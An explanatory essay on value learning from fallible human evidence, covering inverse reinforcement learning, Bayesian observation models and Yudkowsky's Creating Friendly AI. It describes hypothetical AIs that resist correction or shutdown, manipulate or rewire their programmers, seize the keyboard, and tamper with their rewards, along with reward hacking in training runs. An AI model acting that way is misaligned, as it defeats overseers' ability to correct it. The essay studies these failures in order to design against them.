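# Inferring values from the instructions and behavior of fallible programmers

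## How statements and actions can be evidence about values

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how machines can infer what people want from what they say and do. The evidence can be a typed instruction, a demonstration, a choice between two options or a correction. People misspeak, forget things, hold mistaken beliefs and sometimes act against their own wishes, so a machine that learns from them must make assumptions about how they err. In an early treatment of the problem, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) asked how to recover an agent's goals from its behavior. In another, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length design document from the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky (2001) asked how an AI should treat statements from programmers who make mistakes.

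### An instruction with something missing

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to drive to a target. Alice expects lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a rule that rewards reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. When the robot encounters lava, which her rule doesn't cover, it drives straight into it and is destroyed.

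Alice may have left lava out of her rule because she does not mind it, or because she never thought of it. The rule's wording is the same in both cases, so studying it more closely will not show which explanation is right. To choose between them, a reader needs an assumption about how often, and under what circumstances, engineers leave out something they care about.

Such gaps occur in ordinary engineering. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training models by trial and reward, describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.50 while exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer, fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The model had drifted into behavior that looked busy, well-grounded and well-formatted, and the developers' reward scored this behavior highly. The collapse recurred after they doubled the maximum output length, which suggested that the reward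 itself was the cause.

### Bayes' rule for values

Bayes' rule states how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. Here the hypotheses are candidate accounts of what a person values, and the data are the person's statements or actions:

P(values | data) ∝ P(values) × P(data | values)

P(values) is the prior, the probability of each candidate before the data arrive. P(data | values) is the observation model, or likelihood, which is the assumed probability that a person with those values would produce this statement or action. The left side is the posterior, the probability of each candidate given the data. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Multiplying each candidate's prior by its likelihood, then dividing by the total across all candidates, gives posterior probabilities that add up to one.

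The observation model contains all the assumptions about human error. If it gives a high probability to typing "X" only when the person wants X, then typing "X" is strong evidence that they want it. The evidence is weak if people often type "X" while wanting something else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that even a complete scoring rule that a person writes for a machine is an observation about what the person wants, and that it needs its own observation model.

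The same treatment covers very different kinds of evidence. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes each kind as a choice from a set of alternatives. A person who compares two robot movements chooses from a set of two. A person who demonstrates a movement chooses from all available movements. Someone who pushes a robot's arm aside chooses from all possible pushes, and each push stands for the altered path it would produce. The sets differ, so the observation models differ too, even if the underlying values are the same.

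### Reward, policy and regret

Researchers usually state the problem using the terms of a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of step-by-step decisions. A *state* is a situation, such as the robot's position on a map. An *action* is something the agent can do there. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state and action, and here it represents what someone values. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and its value is the total reward the agent is expected to collect by following it.

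In a simplified version of Alice's problem, with invented numbers, a robot must choose between two paths to a target. The short path takes three moves and crosses one square of lava. The long path takes five moves, all on dirt. Alice's written reward function subtracts 1 point per move and adds 10 points at the target, so the short path scores 7 and the long path scores 5. Her true reward function, which reflects her actual values, also subtracts 20 points for lava, so the short path scores −13 and the long path still scores 5. *Regret* is the value lost by following one policy instead of the best one, measured by the true reward function. A robot that takes the short path therefore incurs a regret of 5 − (−13) = 18.

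Regret is a better measure of value learning than the more obvious alternatives. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) settle on the difference in value between the learned and true policies under the true reward function, which equals regret whenever the observed person acts optimally. They reject comparing the learned reward numbers with the true ones because different numbers can produce the same best policy. Doubling every reward in Alice's example, for instance, doesn't change which path is best. They also consider counting the states in which the two policies disagree, but a single state can be the one that matters, as the fork is here.

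Suppose that, before Alice's rule arrives, the robot's program gives even odds to two hypotheses: Alice counts lava as a loss of 20 points, or she does not mind it. A literal observation model might assume that engineers list what they care about and forget an important item one time in a hundred. Her silence about lava then has a probability of 0.01 if she minds it and 1 if she does not, so the posterior probability that she minds drops from 50% to about 1%. The expected value of the short path is then 6.8, higher than the long path's 5, so the robot drives into the lava.

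Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose a different observation model. They assume that designers tend to write rules that lead to good behavior *in the environment the designer had in mind*. Alice tested her robot where there was no lava, so a lava penalty would not have changed its behavior there. She was therefore equally likely to leave lava out of the rule whether or not she minds it, and the posterior stays at 50%. The short path now has an expected value of −3, so the robot takes the long path. Both calculations use the same prior and the same rule, and only the observation model differs. The result still depends on the prior, because the long path wins only if the probability that Alice minds lava exceeds 10%. A program that began below that figure would drive into the lava under either model.

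The researchers tested their version in a grid world with grass, dirt, target and lava squares. They combined the inference with risk-averse planning, which steers away from places where the reward is uncertain. The combination substantially outperformed a robot that took the written reward literally. In two of the four test conditions, the designer had built no lava detector. But Alice, the designer, is fictional, and her rule does work well on the training map. The tests therefore show how well the inference works when its observation model holds, but not how closely working engineers fit that model.

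### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function and a program searches for a policy that scores well. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), someone observes a policy, or samples of behavior, and infers the reward function. Russell introduced the idea in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), two years before his paper with Ng. Control theory had a related problem earlier, and *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces the first formulation to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on the inverse problem of optimal control.

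Rawat and Rust write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that Ng and Russell wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to build agents that behave well in a particular domain when nobody can write the reward function by hand. A reward function is also more useful than a policy when the environment changes. If someone builds a bridge over Alice's lava, the policy "take the long path" becomes bad advice, but the reward function still gives the right answer. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of estimated the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips, and improved the overall quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

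*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) defines the problem as finding a reward function that makes the observed policy optimal in a known environment. Its central assumption is that the input is "observed, optimal behavior". In Bayesian terms, this is an observation model that gives zero probability to any suboptimal action.

The fork shows how much we can infer with such an assumption. Suppose the penalty for lava is an unknown number c and the other rewards are known. If a person who always acts optimally walks the long path, they must value it at least as highly as the short one, so 5 ≥ 7 − c and c is at least 2. This is only a lower bound, so a penalty of 3 fits the observation as well as a penalty of 3,000. If the other rewards are unknown too, a reward function that is zero everywhere also fits, because it makes every policy optimal.

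Ng and Russell called this difficulty degeneracy. They proposed preferring the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from its rivals, which turns the search into a linear program, a standard optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. At the fork, the long path beats the short one by c − 2 points, so this preference favors the largest penalty the modeler allows. The person's walk provides no evidence for the preference, which is a convention for choosing among answers.

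Assuming that the person acts optimally leads to larger errors when they make a mistake. Suppose someone who counts lava as a loss of 20 walks the long path ninety-nine times and once, distracted, takes the short one. If both choices were optimal, the paths must be worth the same, so c must equal exactly 2. Without the mistake, the same assumption would have given a loose but correct bound on c instead of a precise value that is badly wrong. Later researchers relaxed the assumption by giving worse options a smaller probability instead of ruling them out. But a later theorem shows that behavior alone cannot determine the reward function without some assumption about the person's rationality.

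### Four kinds of fallibility

An observation model has to describe errors. Whether more data will help depends on whether those errors recur when a person is asked again.

*Random slips*, such as a rater pressing the wrong key or a walker taking a wrong turn, are independent of one another and have no consistent direction, so repetition averages them out. If each answer to a yes-or-no question has an 80% chance of being right, the majority of three independent answers is right about 90% of the time, and the majority of eleven about 99%.

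*Systematic bias* recurs in the same direction, so more data increases confidence in the estimate without making it more accurate. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports an example in which a summarization model trained on about 60,000 human judgments learned to copy whole sentences from the source. It did so 71% of the time for online posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters still preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries in 96% of comparisons for posts and 84% for articles.

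Part of the explanation is that copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The researchers thought this could not explain why copied text beat the human summaries. They concluded that the raters had judged something other than the intended quality, and pointed out that a rater who mainly checks for copying can work quickly. If that is right, another 60,000 judgments from the same raters would have reinforced the preference for copied text.

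A *false belief* can lead people to give instructions that don't serve their values, while leaving the values themselves unchanged. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where one party, the Dexters, insists on driving on the right and another, the Sinisters, insists on the left. Both want fewer traffic accidents, but they disagree about which side of the road causes more of them. Dexters will answer "right" no matter how often they are asked. Accident statistics could change their answer, which distinguishes a false belief from a bias that persists despite correct information. A machine that treated the answer as a statement of values would infer that Dexters value driving on the right for its own sake, and would keep trying to satisfy that preference even after the statistics had proved the Dexters wrong.

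A *common-cause error* is a single fault that corrupts many statements at once, possibly including statements about how reliable the others are. Suppose two reviewers each make a mistake 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If all their mistakes come from the same faulty manual, both are wrong in 10% of cases, and adding a hundred reviewers with the same manual would not lower that figure. Yudkowsky concludes that whether one discovered mistake should lower trust in other statements depends on how far mistakes in them might share its cause. A programmer's slip on one question casts little doubt on the methods that programmer taught the AI for catching slips, but a deliberate lie casts doubt on nearly everything, because a liar has reason to corrupt those methods too.

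The 2019 language-model project also ran into a fault of this kind. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model toward the text raters liked least. Such a mistake would usually be obvious because the model would produce incoherent text. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the output close to natural language, and the two changes together left the model fluent. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote only that, even when the opening it had to continue was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

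More ratings could not have helped, because the same sign error would have reversed their effect too. The researchers suggested giving every rater a separate way to halt the training, modeled on the cord that Toyota's assembly workers pull to stop the line.

### Two lines of work

Yudkowsky's document, published on 15 June 2001, the year after Ng and Russell's paper, is about programmers who type sentences to an AI. One of its dialogues shows the danger of treating a sentence as final. A programmer types "Love thy mommy and daddy", and the AI sets out to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. When the programmer protests, the AI replies that revising its goals would make the copies less likely. In Yudkowsky's design, the AI instead treats the sentence as evidence about something the programmer knows imperfectly, and uses Bayes' rule to decide how far to believe it.

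Both works treat values as hidden and what a person says or does as evidence about them. Ng and Russell assume an expert who never errs, whereas Yudkowsky gives his programmers an explicit probability of saying the wrong thing. In 2007, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir made a comparable allowance for error in IRL by adding a prior over reward functions and a likelihood that, as Rawat and Rust describe it, treats departures from the best action as optimization errors.

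*Creating Friendly AI* contains no evidence that the earlier paper influenced it. Its reference list includes work by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on how the framing of a question changes people's decisions, but nothing on IRL. The author could still have known about IRL, but the evidence shows only that the two works are similar.

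## Programmer statements as fallible evidence in Creating Friendly AI

Yudkowsky calls an AI "Friendly" if it benefits people and does not harm them. In his design, Friendliness is the only *supergoal*, a goal that the AI holds for its own sake. Every other goal is a *subgoal*, which the AI pursues only because it expects doing so to serve the supergoal. Programmers have to convey what Friendliness is, and they will get parts of it wrong. To deal with these errors, Yudkowsky proposes *external reference semantics*, in which the AI treats its stated supergoals as hypotheses about something outside itself and what programmers type as evidence about that thing.

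The design has not been implemented. Commenters in a later forum thread, *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, report that Yudkowsky considers the document obsolete and that a proposal called Coherent Extrapolated Volition has largely replaced it. The document's treatment of programmer error is still unusually explicit, and includes a probability for each kind of mistake.

### Goals that block their own correction

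Suppose an AI has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and regards them as correct by definition. The programmers decide that G3 was a mistake and try to delete it. The AI predicts that all three goals will be fulfilled if it stops them, but only G1 and G2 if it doesn't, because its future self would no longer work toward G3, so it stops them.

The AI can make this calculation without malice or a wish to survive, because it judges the deletion by the goals that the programmers want to change, and by those goals almost any change is a loss. The AI that took "Love thy mommy and daddy" as an order to make copies of its programmer resists correction for the same reason. Yudkowsky notes one exception, which is that an AI threatened with destruction might find it rational to give way, though cheating would be better still if it could get away with it.

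Subgoals don't cause this problem. If an AI pursues S1 only because it expects S1 to lead to G1, and new evidence shows that it won't, the AI loses nothing by dropping S1. It can even see in advance that it should drop S1 if such evidence arrives. Yudkowsky wants supergoals to be open to evidence in the same way. In *Creating Friendly AI*, a wiki summary of Yudkowsky's document, Alex_Altair writes that this becomes necessary when an AI can resist changes to its supergoals or form the idea that it ought to protect them.

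### Three ways to represent a goal

Putting the programmer's approval at the top of the goal system does not solve the problem. In Yudkowsky's second version of the dialogue, the AI accepts that it misunderstood "love" and concludes that its real supergoal must be to maximize the programmer's satisfaction with its goal system. It then offers to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction. The programmer objects that satisfaction matters only because of the things that produce it. The AI agrees that the programmer is currently dissatisfied with the plan, but replies that the rewiring will soon change that.

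Yudkowsky gave a numerical example of this failure in a later post, *Morality as Fixed Computation*. An AI built to do what its programmer wants scores 20 if the programmer weakly wants X and there are 20 units of X, and 60 if the programmer strongly wants Y and there are 30 units of Y. If X is hard to obtain and Y is iron atoms, the AI does best by making the programmer crave iron. The post compares a calculator built to compute 2 + 3 with one built to compute what it will itself display when someone presses those keys, so that whatever the second one displays is correct.

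*Creating Friendly AI* (2001) distinguishes three ways in which an AI could represent its goal. In one, the AI aims at *whatever its concept of Friendliness contains*, where the concept is an entry in memory with a label such as G0025. Such an AI can replace the contents with something easier to achieve, because "I am achieving the content of G0025" remains true after the swap. Yudkowsky calls this failure by self-tampering "wireheading". Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, cite a biological parallel in which rats that could stimulate their own pleasure centers by pressing a button forgot to eat and sleep.

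The AI might instead aim at *a fixed description*, such as "fulfill requests, don't violate volitions". The AI would then count switching to an easier description as failure, since the future has to satisfy the description the AI holds today. But it would also count the programmers' improvements to the description as failure for the same reason, so it would wrongly resist correction, as in the G3 example.

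Under external reference semantics, the AI aims at *actual Friendliness*, and its description of Friendliness is only its current best approximation, to which Yudkowsky assigns a probability of 92% in one example. The AI gains nothing by merely rewriting the description, because that doesn't change what Friendliness actually is. But it welcomes corrections from the programmers, because they may make the description more accurate.

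Preventing tampering without making an agent rigid remains a research problem. Everitt and colleagues study agents that can alter the program that computes their reward. One remedy is to have the agent judge possible futures by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by installing an easier one. But this alone can give the agent a reason to avoid the user who might correct that function, and the researchers count preventing such updates as tampering too.

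### One hundred thousand possible worlds

To use a statement as evidence, the AI needs an observation model of its programmers. Yudkowsky illustrates one with 100,000 imagined possible worlds. Some action X is Friendly in 90,000 of them, so the prior probability that X is Friendly is 90%. The programmers may approve of X, object to it or say nothing, and the number of worlds with each response implies how often they give it.

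| The programmer types | Worlds where X is Friendly (90,000) | Worlds where X is unFriendly (10,000) | What the AI then believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X is Friendly" | 72,000 (80%) | 100 (1%, mistaken approval) | 99.86% Friendly |
| "X is unFriendly" | 9 (0.01%, mistaken objection) | 9,000 (90%) | 99.90% unFriendly |
| nothing | 17,991 (19.99%) | 900 (9%, missed warning) | 95.24% Friendly |

Reading "X is Friendly" narrows the AI's possibilities to the 72,100 worlds where the programmer types that, and X is Friendly in 72,000 of them, or 99.86%. An objection narrows them to 9,009 worlds, and X is unFriendly in 9,000 of those, so the probability that X is unFriendly rises from 10% to 99.90%. Silence leaves 18,891 worlds, and X is Friendly in 95.24% of them. Silence is a slight sign of consent because these programmers speak up more often about harmful things than about harmless ones.

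A single objection can overturn a 90% prior because the programmers almost never object by mistake. In Yudkowsky's other example, one person in a hundred has cancer, and a medical test detects 98% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Of 10,000 people, 98 with cancer and 990 without it test positive, so a positive result means only a 9% chance of cancer. The test misses fewer cases than the programmers do, but a positive result is much weaker evidence than an objection because so many healthy people test positive.

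The AI's 99.90% confidence that X is unFriendly after an objection therefore depends heavily on there being only nine worlds in which a programmer objects by mistake. If programmers wrongly objected to 1% of Friendly things, the same rate at which they wrongly approve of unFriendly ones, there would be 900 such worlds, and the AI's confidence would be 90.9%.

The figures reuse the counts from an earlier example about whether curiosity leads to discoveries, with the labels reversed. Yudkowsky writes that the numbers in that example were "pulled out of a hat", although he chose the proportions deliberately. He adds that it might not be a good idea for an AI to use numerical probabilities at all. The model also applies the same error rates to easy and hard questions, a simplification also found in work on learning from human preferences.

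### Why an uncertain AI wants more input

Because the AI's current description of Friendliness may be wrong, the AI should be less confident that its plans are Friendly. If a future has a 90% chance of meeting the description, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct, Yudkowsky gives that future an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of being Friendly. This is the chance that both conditions hold, assuming they are independent. The chance that the future is Friendly may be higher, since it could be Friendly even if the description is wrong.

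In most decisions this discount makes no difference, because it applies equally to every option. It matters when an option affects what the AI can learn. Suppose Friendliness is either X or Y, and the AI will choose correctly 90% of the time if it asks the programmers and 50% of the time if it doesn't. Asking is better whether the answer is X or Y, so the AI can see that it should ask without knowing the answer. By the same reasoning, it should avoid any action that would cut it off from the programmers. In the last version of the "mommy and daddy" dialogue, the AI judges that a ten-second delay is far less harmful than accidentally obliterating the Midwest, so it checks whether the programmer really wanted copies.

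If the AI reads the attempt to delete G3 as an objection, it no longer has a reason to resist. Suppose it starts out 90% confident that G3 belongs to Friendliness. With the error rates in the table, the objection lowers that confidence to 0.1%, so resisting would only protect a goal it no longer believes in.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives a mathematical version of this argument. A robot tries to maximize a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The human can press an off switch, which the robot can disable. If the robot treats a press as evidence that its estimate was wrong, it has an incentive to leave the switch working, provided the human is not too irrational.

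Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, extended the analysis to a human who sends the robot noisy preferences, for example between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot can make a new recipe, do nothing or defer to the human, who may let it proceed or switch it off. They showed that the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility, but that this uncertainty isn't enough, because the human's rationality also matters. They also assumed that the robot knows how noisy the human's choices are, which a real AI would have to find out.

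An AI may want information from its programmers without accepting their control. If it could learn everything it needed by watching them, it would have no reason to defer to them afterward. If it foresaw this, it might prefer to avoid a shutdown until it had finished learning.

### The ceiling on trust

An AI must also learn how reliable its programmers are, and at first it learns this from the programmers themselves. They tell it that their statements are strong evidence of the truth, and a young AI has little other evidence about their reliability. Yudkowsky calls the resulting problem the "Crisis of Bayesian Affirmation".

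Circular support of this kind can still be correct, and the AI can check it. If programmers give 95% confidence to each of 100 statements, and 95 turn out to be true, their claim to reliability was accurate. If they claim 99% and only 95 are true, the AI will learn to read "99%" as 95%. Programmers who exaggerate their confidence to make the AI more obedient will therefore teach it to discount their stated confidence.

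If an AI learns from another source to doubt its programmers, they can't remove that doubt by saying they are trustworthy. Yudkowsky imagines a mature AI that reads about human nature on the Internet. It concludes that there is at least a 0.2% chance that its programmers are so caught up in biased beliefs that they vastly overstate their confidence in everything, including their own reliability. Programmers like this would say they are trustworthy, just as trustworthy programmers would. If both are equally likely to say so, Bayes' rule leaves the 0.2% unchanged. The AI's confidence in any programmer statement then can't exceed 99.8% unless it finds independent grounds for trusting the programmers.

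The figures of 99.86% and 99.90% from the 100,000 worlds both exceed that ceiling. An AI with this suspicion would have to revise the error rates used to calculate them, starting with the assumption that programmers object by mistake only once in 10,000 cases.

Programmers can't avoid the problem by writing trust into the source code, since an AI that understands its code will eventually realize that they wrote it. But Yudkowsky does not expect a 0.2% doubt to turn the AI against its programmers. The AI should also consider that it might be deluded, and he hopes it would put that chance above 2%.

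Errors that the AI discovers may matter more than errors it only considers possible. Many honest mistakes with separate causes only lower the AI's confidence in programmer statements, whereas a deliberate lie can also corrupt the methods it uses to find errors. If the AI thinks a lie is unlikely, it can note the possibility and move on. But if it catches its programmers telling further lies to support a lie about the basis of its goals, it may have to discard nearly everything they taught it.

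The AI could still rely on anything it can trace to a source outside the liars' control. Yudkowsky suggests that *Creating Friendly AI* might be such a source, provided the Singularity Institute had no part in the deception.

### When agreement has a common cause

The following worked example is the present author's own, with numbers that do not come from Yudkowsky. Suppose X is equally likely to be Friendly or unFriendly, and that each programmer statement has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. If three statements agree that X is Friendly, the probability that they are right is

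0.95³ / (0.95³ + 0.05³) = 99.985%.

Now add a 2% chance that the programmers' whole view is inverted, so that they sincerely take Friendly things to be unFriendly and the reverse. They still misreport their own view 5% of the time. The probability of hearing "X is Friendly" three times is then:

- if X is Friendly: 0.98 × 0.95³ + 0.02 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.8402
- if X is unFriendly: 0.98 × 0.05³ + 0.02 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.0173

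The probability that X is Friendly is therefore 0.8402 / (0.8402 + 0.0173), or about 98.0%. Further statements barely change it.

| Agreeing statements | Independent errors only | With a 2% chance of inversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 93.2% |
| 2 | 99.72% | 97.7% |
| 3 | 99.985% | 98.0% |
| 10 | over 99.999999% | 98.0% |

The limit is exactly 98%, no matter how many statements the AI collects. Programmers with an inverted view agree with one another as consistently as programmers with a sound one, so the AI cannot tell from their agreement which view they hold.

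Further agreement among witnesses can even reduce confidence. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, modeled police line-ups using error rates from experiments with witnesses. A witness at a fair line-up picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. If the line-up is biased, perhaps because the suspect is conspicuous, they assume that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. With even prior odds of guilt and one line-up in a hundred biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% certainty. If only one in ten thousand is biased, confidence peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three.

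Confidence falls in this model because witnesses at a fair line-up often disagree, so a long run of unanimous identifications is a sign of bias. Gunn and colleagues find the same logic in ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant went free if the judges unanimously condemned him to death. In the programmer example, confidence levels off instead, because answers are equally uniform whether the views behind them are sound or inverted.

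The AI can raise the ceiling only with evidence unaffected by the shared fault. Suppose the programmers correctly answer a question that the AI can check for itself, and programmers with an inverted view would answer it correctly only 5% of the time. The chance of inversion then falls from 2% to about 0.1%, and the ceiling rises to about 99.9%.

Yudkowsky argues that the AI can test claims about programmer reliability by checking the programmers' factual statements. For example, it can find out whether curiosity leads to discoveries by counting discoveries. It can't measure Friendliness in a comparable way, because all it knows about Friendliness is the current description it built from what the programmers told it. The programmers' good record on factual questions supports their statements about values only if the faults that would corrupt those statements would also have caused factual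 errors.

### When a "probability" is only a weight

Yudkowsky warns that a system could attach numbers to its supergoals and adjust them when certain events occur, yet still be no different from a system whose goals have different strengths. He writes, "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one." In such a system, the events that adjust the numbers become the real goal. If the words "X is Friendly" raise the number for something easy to do, the AI has a reason to make those words appear by any available means.

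Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, offer a formal test for this. In their example, a child adopts whichever career goal a parent names. The goal of becoming a banker yields a reward of 10 and the goal of becoming a doctor yields 1. If the parents are certain to agree, but the child doesn't know on which career, asking either parent reveals something that was already settled. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the goal. The researchers call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if it satisfies

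P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all environments μ.

Here R is a reward function, h is the history of what the agent has done and seen, and μ is a possible environment. Each environment fixes how probable each reward function is, and the agent's experience can only help it work out which environment it is in.

Armstrong and colleagues show that it isn't enough to prevent the agent from shifting the probabilities on average. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the average is unchanged, but the agent now only has to lose on purpose to earn its reward.

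The example of the 100,000 worlds passes the test. In each world, X is either Friendly or unFriendly before anyone types anything. If we weight the AI's three possible conclusions by how often it would reach each one, the average probability that X is Friendly is still 90%.

A harder case is a message that the AI has caused itself. Suppose it takes over the keyboard, or rewires the programmer, so that "X is Friendly" is certain to appear. An AI that understands what it has done knows that the words would now appear in all 100,000 worlds. X is Friendly in 90,000 of them, so the probability stays at 90% and the AI gains nothing by tampering. An AI that applies the original error rates regardless of who caused the message will raise the probability to 99.86%. Its "probability" is only a weight, and it has the same incentive to tamper as the AI that wanted to rewire its programmer's brain.

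To pass, then, the design needs a table of error rates, and the AI must also know how those rates change when it interferes. Yudkowsky explains this second part in words rather than equations, saying that the programmers' statements are evidence because their knowledge of Friendliness causes them to type what they do. He also concedes that probabilistic supergoals are not safe without the rest of the architecture.

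Even an AI that passed the test could be learning the wrong thing. If it defined Friendliness as whatever the programmers typed on the first day, nothing it did after that day could influence the definition, but any mistakes in what they typed would be permanent. The formula requires a rule that links each possible world to a goal, but it doesn't require the rule to be a good one. The simplest version of Yudkowsky's design makes this link by assuming that the programmers know what Friendliness is. Once an AI asks how they came to know it, the design also needs a way to examine the causes of their statements, which Yudkowsky describes using the terms shapers, anchors and causal validity.

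## Tracing a mistaken instruction to its causes

Yudkowsky expected a capable AI to eventually ask where its programmers got their knowledge of Friendliness. To prepare for that question, he designed the AI to learn the reasons behind an instruction, so that it could correct the instruction if it was based on a mistake.

### From instructions to the rule behind them

Yudkowsky begins with an AI that controls a city's traffic. Its programmers tell it that vehicle 4,383 should travel to its destination at 40 miles per hour, then give the same instruction for vehicle 4,384 and thousands of others, one at a time. A falling refrigerator hits all the programmers before they get to vehicle 4,145. A person in the AI's place would send that vehicle to its destination at 40 miles per hour too. The AI will do so only if it expects its goal to follow some pattern.

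It could come to expect this in several ways. It could assume that its goal stays the same over time, so that a guess about what the programmers would have said is also a guess about the goal. It could look for the shortest description of all the instructions so far ("every vehicle, 40 mph") and apply that to the new case. Or it could study the programmers themselves and discover that they were deriving each instruction from one general rule they had in mind, which would then be better evidence than any single instruction.

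Even a weak expectation affects what the AI does. If it gives a 10% chance to the goal being constant over time, and a 10% chance to the programmers saying "40" for this vehicle, it has 1% confidence in an instruction that nobody gave. If nothing counts against that instruction, 1% is enough for the AI to move the vehicle. The AI can also start to doubt odd instructions. If a programmer says, with a stated confidence of only 0.001%, that vehicle 4,145 should go at 39, the AI will still think 40 is more likely.

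### Shapers and the five-step correction

A *shaper* is anything that produces a person's goals or modifies the other influences on them. Yudkowsky gives the example of a proposal to count requests from people whose surnames end in "p" half as much as anyone else's. Most people would reject it at once and, if asked why, might cite the moral equality of persons. That principle is a shaper, and it rests on another that Yudkowsky calls moral symmetry, the expectation that a person singled out for special treatment must differ from others in some way that justifies it. Moral symmetry rests in turn on a third shaper, the habit of expecting everything to have a cause.

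If the proposer replies that such people give 90% of all mime performances and deserve what they get, the argument now includes a factual claim that the AI can check.

People also approve of some influences on their morality and reject others. Many would try to compensate for the way that ideas spread by appealing to hatred and fear. Yudkowsky expects them to reject rationalization, in which someone settles on a conclusion first and finds the justification afterward, and to reject false factual beliefs even more firmly. An AI that has learned these attitudes knows which parts of a person's reasoning to keep when it takes an instruction apart. The correction then goes as follows:

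1. The programmer says A, a statement about what is moral.
2. The AI works out that the programmer said A because of a principle, B, and a factual belief, C.
3. The AI discovers that C is false.
4. It keeps B and replaces C with the correct belief, D.
5. From B and D it derives a new moral statement, E.

For example, the Dexters insist that cars should keep right (A) because they want fewer accidents (B) and believe the right is safer (C). If statistics show that the left is safer (D), an AI that traces A to its causes can conclude that cars should keep left (E). It can reach this answer, which no Dexter has ever given, even if every Dexter agrees on A. If it merely lowered its trust in the Dexters, it would know only that A was doubtful.

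The second step is the hardest, because different combinations of principle and belief can produce the same A. Yudkowsky says that people on such a planet would choose sides partly out of loyalty to their own faction. If loyalty explains part of a Dexter's answer, the AI has to decide whether loyalty is a principle to keep or a fault to remove, and it can't determine this from accident statistics. Whether more knowledge of causes could settle such cases depends on how much behavior can reveal, which a later section examines.

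Yudkowsky expected a young AI's guesses about shapers to be useless, or right only by coincidence, and thought they might still be unreliable when the AI first became able to improve itself rapidly. The general idea of a shaper could help sooner, because an AI that knows programmers can err and learn from their mistakes has a reason to let their later statements override their earlier ones.

Yudkowsky also hoped that shapers would make the result depend less on who did the programming. People who have to justify themselves tend to appeal to things their listeners also accept, so repeatedly asking "why?" should lead toward common ground. This holds even for rationalizations, since people choose ones that others will accept. He therefore predicted that two AIs taught by different people would end up with more similar philosophies than their teachers had. He offered no test of this prediction,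 which depends on there being enough common ground to settle the questions on which the teachers disagree.

An AI with shapers does not try to satisfy them directly. For example, moral symmetry helps explain the content of the AI's supergoal, but gives the AI no reason to make the world symmetrical. The AI also must not alter a programmer's brain to make the programmer's principles fit its plans.

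### Anchors

Programmers often can't give all the reasons for a judgment. Yudkowsky proposes an *anchor* for such cases, a piece of goal content whose causes are not fully known. A programmer who says "I think X is a bad idea, but I'm not sure I know all my reasons" is directing the AI to whatever was happening in her mind when she decided to say so. Yudkowsky treats that mental event as a physical fact that the AI can investigate by asking her probing questions or reasoning from what it knows about people. A far more advanced AI might scan her brain without harming it.

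When programmers make an ordinary statement, they ask the AI to trust them until they explain it, but when they give an anchor, they don't have an explanation and are asking the AI to help find one.

A negative anchor marks something as undesirable, which can preserve a sound judgment even when the argument given for it is bad. Suppose the programmers forbid X and give a reason that the AI later finds to be fallacious. If the ban rested only on that reason, the AI would drop it. If the programmers had also made X a negative anchor, the AI would give some probability to there being a valid reason that nobody had put into words, and would look for it.

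Yudkowsky was more cautious about positive anchors, which mark something as desirable. An AI might use one to justify any reasoning that reached the approved conclusion, although the anchor is supposed to refer only to the programmers' actual reasons.

Programmers may be tempted to anchor everything they care about at maximum strength, starting with "don't kill humans". Yudkowsky calls this anchor abuse. The AI will correctly conclude that the programmers set these anchors because they were nervous, and any reason to think their nervousness was unfounded will then count against all the anchors at once.

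Suppose programmers issue ten negative anchors, and each has a 10% chance of having no valid reason behind it. If those chances are independent, the probability that none of the ten has a valid reason is one in ten billion. Now suppose that the same nervousness produced all ten, and that the AI sees a 5% chance that this nervousness is baseless, in which case all the anchors are too. The probability that none has a valid reason is then at least 5%. Stating the anchors more emphatically doesn't lower this figure, because the nervousness also causes the emphasis.

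Yudkowsky advises programmers to use an anchor only when there is real uncertainty about the reasons. If they instead believe that an argument for crossing some line would more likely reveal a fault in the AI than in themselves, they should tell the AI exactly that. He calls this an ethical injunction.

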